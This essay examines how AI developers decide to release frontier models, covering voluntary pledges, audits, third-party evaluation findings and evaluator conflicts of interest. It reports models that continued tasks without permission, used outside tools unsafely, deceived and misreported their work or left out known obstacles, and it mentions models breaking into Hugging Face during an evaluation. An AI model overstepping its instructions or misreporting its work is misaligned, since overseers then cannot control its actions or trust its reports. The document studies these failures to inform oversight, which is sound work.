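The EU code goes furthest, requiring a developer to define measurable levels of risk, allow for errors in its own assessment, and go ahead only if the risks meet its criteria. But the developer writes those criteria, so two companies could sign the code, find the same evidence and reach opposite decisions without either breaking it.

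Illinois has an audit law for AI developers. Auditing a company's procedures is different from evaluating its model, because a developer can follow lenient procedures perfectly and still release an unsafe model.

Six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", NPR reports. These pledges concern who looks at the evidence, so a company could keep them all and still release a model that its auditor thought unsafe.

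OpenAI's leaders propose that companies prove they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass an agreed capability limit, InfoCom reports. For the first limit, they suggest looking at how well people can monitor the model. The proposal leaves open who would enforce this and what part governments might play.

The limits would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity figures and that the measure doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity might indicate when a developer owes the public more evidence, but it can't be used to judge whether that evidence is good enough.

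### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. In its alignment tests, the model sometimes continued tasks without asking permission and tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. OpenAI's Saachi Jain said it did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, but the report didn't identify them, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

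The model had improved in other ways, such as being less lazy, Jain said in a statement quoted in the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*. She added that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but "when we ship it to users, we have an extremely high bar". This fits the loss-ratio rule, since the same fault can do more damage when millions of people use the model.

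OpenAI treated this problem differently from a dangerous capability. Four weeks earlier, it had concluded that GPT-6 Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that crossing this threshold meant the model needed stronger safeguards for release, and the company then released it. Safeguards can keep a capability away from people who would misuse it, but they help less when the model oversteps its instructions while doing ordinary work for an honest user.

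The decision shows that a company will sometimes give up a planned launch because of a bad result. It is less informative about the threshold for release, because OpenAI did not publicly state a required score that GPT-6.1 Astra had missed.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out about seven weeks later. According to the system card that Mowshowitz quotes, it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI had rejected GPT-6.1 Astra on two grounds, one of which was how it reported its work. The new model may have done much better than the rejected one, or its remaining omissions may be minor. Outsiders could tell whether OpenAI held it to the same standard or a lower one if the company had published the threshold and all three models' scores.

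### What happens to outside findings

A test can improve a decision only if a bad result would change what the developer does. The Belfer Center's November 2026 paper *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* looks for public evidence of such changes. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports that governments, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

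Casper and colleagues classed 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own frameworks. For 154 (86%) of the 179 that met their criteria for significant risk, the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response. They found some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, with binding action in only one case.

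The 86% figure is the share of findings that companies did not explicitly link to a specific measure, such as a change to the model or a restriction on access. Some of these findings may still have led to fixes, because companies may fix problems quietly or announce a fix without crediting anyone. For example, OpenAI said it adjusted GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals "after observing regressions", without naming an outside evaluator. A fix announced in those words wouldn't count even if an outsider had prompted it.

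The result is still worrying, because when a company fixes a fault without announcing it, nobody outside the company has a reason to retest. The Belfer Center recommends formal procedures for responding to findings, correcting faults and verifying the corrections, like those used for food, drugs and transport.

Evaluators also have little control over when they stop. NPR reports that SecureBio had four business days with an earlier Astra model, one fewer than OpenAI had agreed to, and reduced the scope of its assessment. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, said outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

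A deadline can make a clean result very weak evidence of safety, though it doesn't bias a test the way stopping at a good result does. Suppose that if a model has a certain fault, evaluators have a 10% chance of finding it each working day. They would find it 34% of the time in four days and 88% of the time in 20. If they start with a 20% estimate that the model has the fault and find nothing, their estimate should fall to about 14% after four days and about 3% after 20.

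Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, says AI companies "have all the bargaining power". *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal. Developers had helped fund some of the external evaluations of their own systems. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but has disclosed that access to unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Accenture, which has evaluators embedded at Anthropic, also has a business relationship with the company to promote its products.

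Some of these ties are hard to avoid. Robin Bloomfield, whose work on safety cases came up earlier, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers. A conflict of interest doesn't make a finding false, but when an evaluator with one reports no problem, readers can't tell whether the evaluator found nothing or chose not to press a point.

OpenAI's November 2026 agreements give outside organisations more access. Four organisations can use some of the same code, training data and model snapshots as OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't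 publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something, so they know where evidence is missing.

### Whether tests should decide

Kaur thinks tests can justify specific claims within limits that a developer can calculate beforehand, but that very rare harms need other evidence. If a harm would appear in one conversation in 100, and the model meets a strict threshold over a few thousand trials of a sensitive, realistic test, it would be wasteful to also require a complete theory of its behaviour.

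A stricter view is that only a full safety case can justify release, since test results still need an argument for why they should carry over to real use and how they combine. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes part of the way, arguing that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. But OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Anyone who holds the strict view should therefore conclude that developers can't currently justify releasing their most capable models, and some people would accept that.

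Others think tests shouldn't be the main basis for the decision. The essay *why ai evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluation organisations reverse the burden of proof, because companies may carry on until somebody shows that a particular system is dangerous. The objection that tests establish only lower bounds on capability supports this view because, if it is right, a developer can't prove a system safe by failing to find danger. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that outsiders can't reliably check whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate.

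The complaint about the burden of proof fairly describes much current practice, but testing doesn't have to work that way. With even starting odds and a loss ratio of 100, a developer with no evidence has to hold the model back. A regulator could write that requirement into law and still let developers meet the burden mainly through tests.

The essay also makes a point that is harder to answer, citing forecasts in which the main danger comes while a company is developing a model, before anyone decides whether to release it. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, so even a perfect test at release would have come too late to prevent this. OpenAI has since cut off live internet access during frontier training. For a sufficiently capable model, the first decision about whether it is safe enough comes before evaluators can test it.
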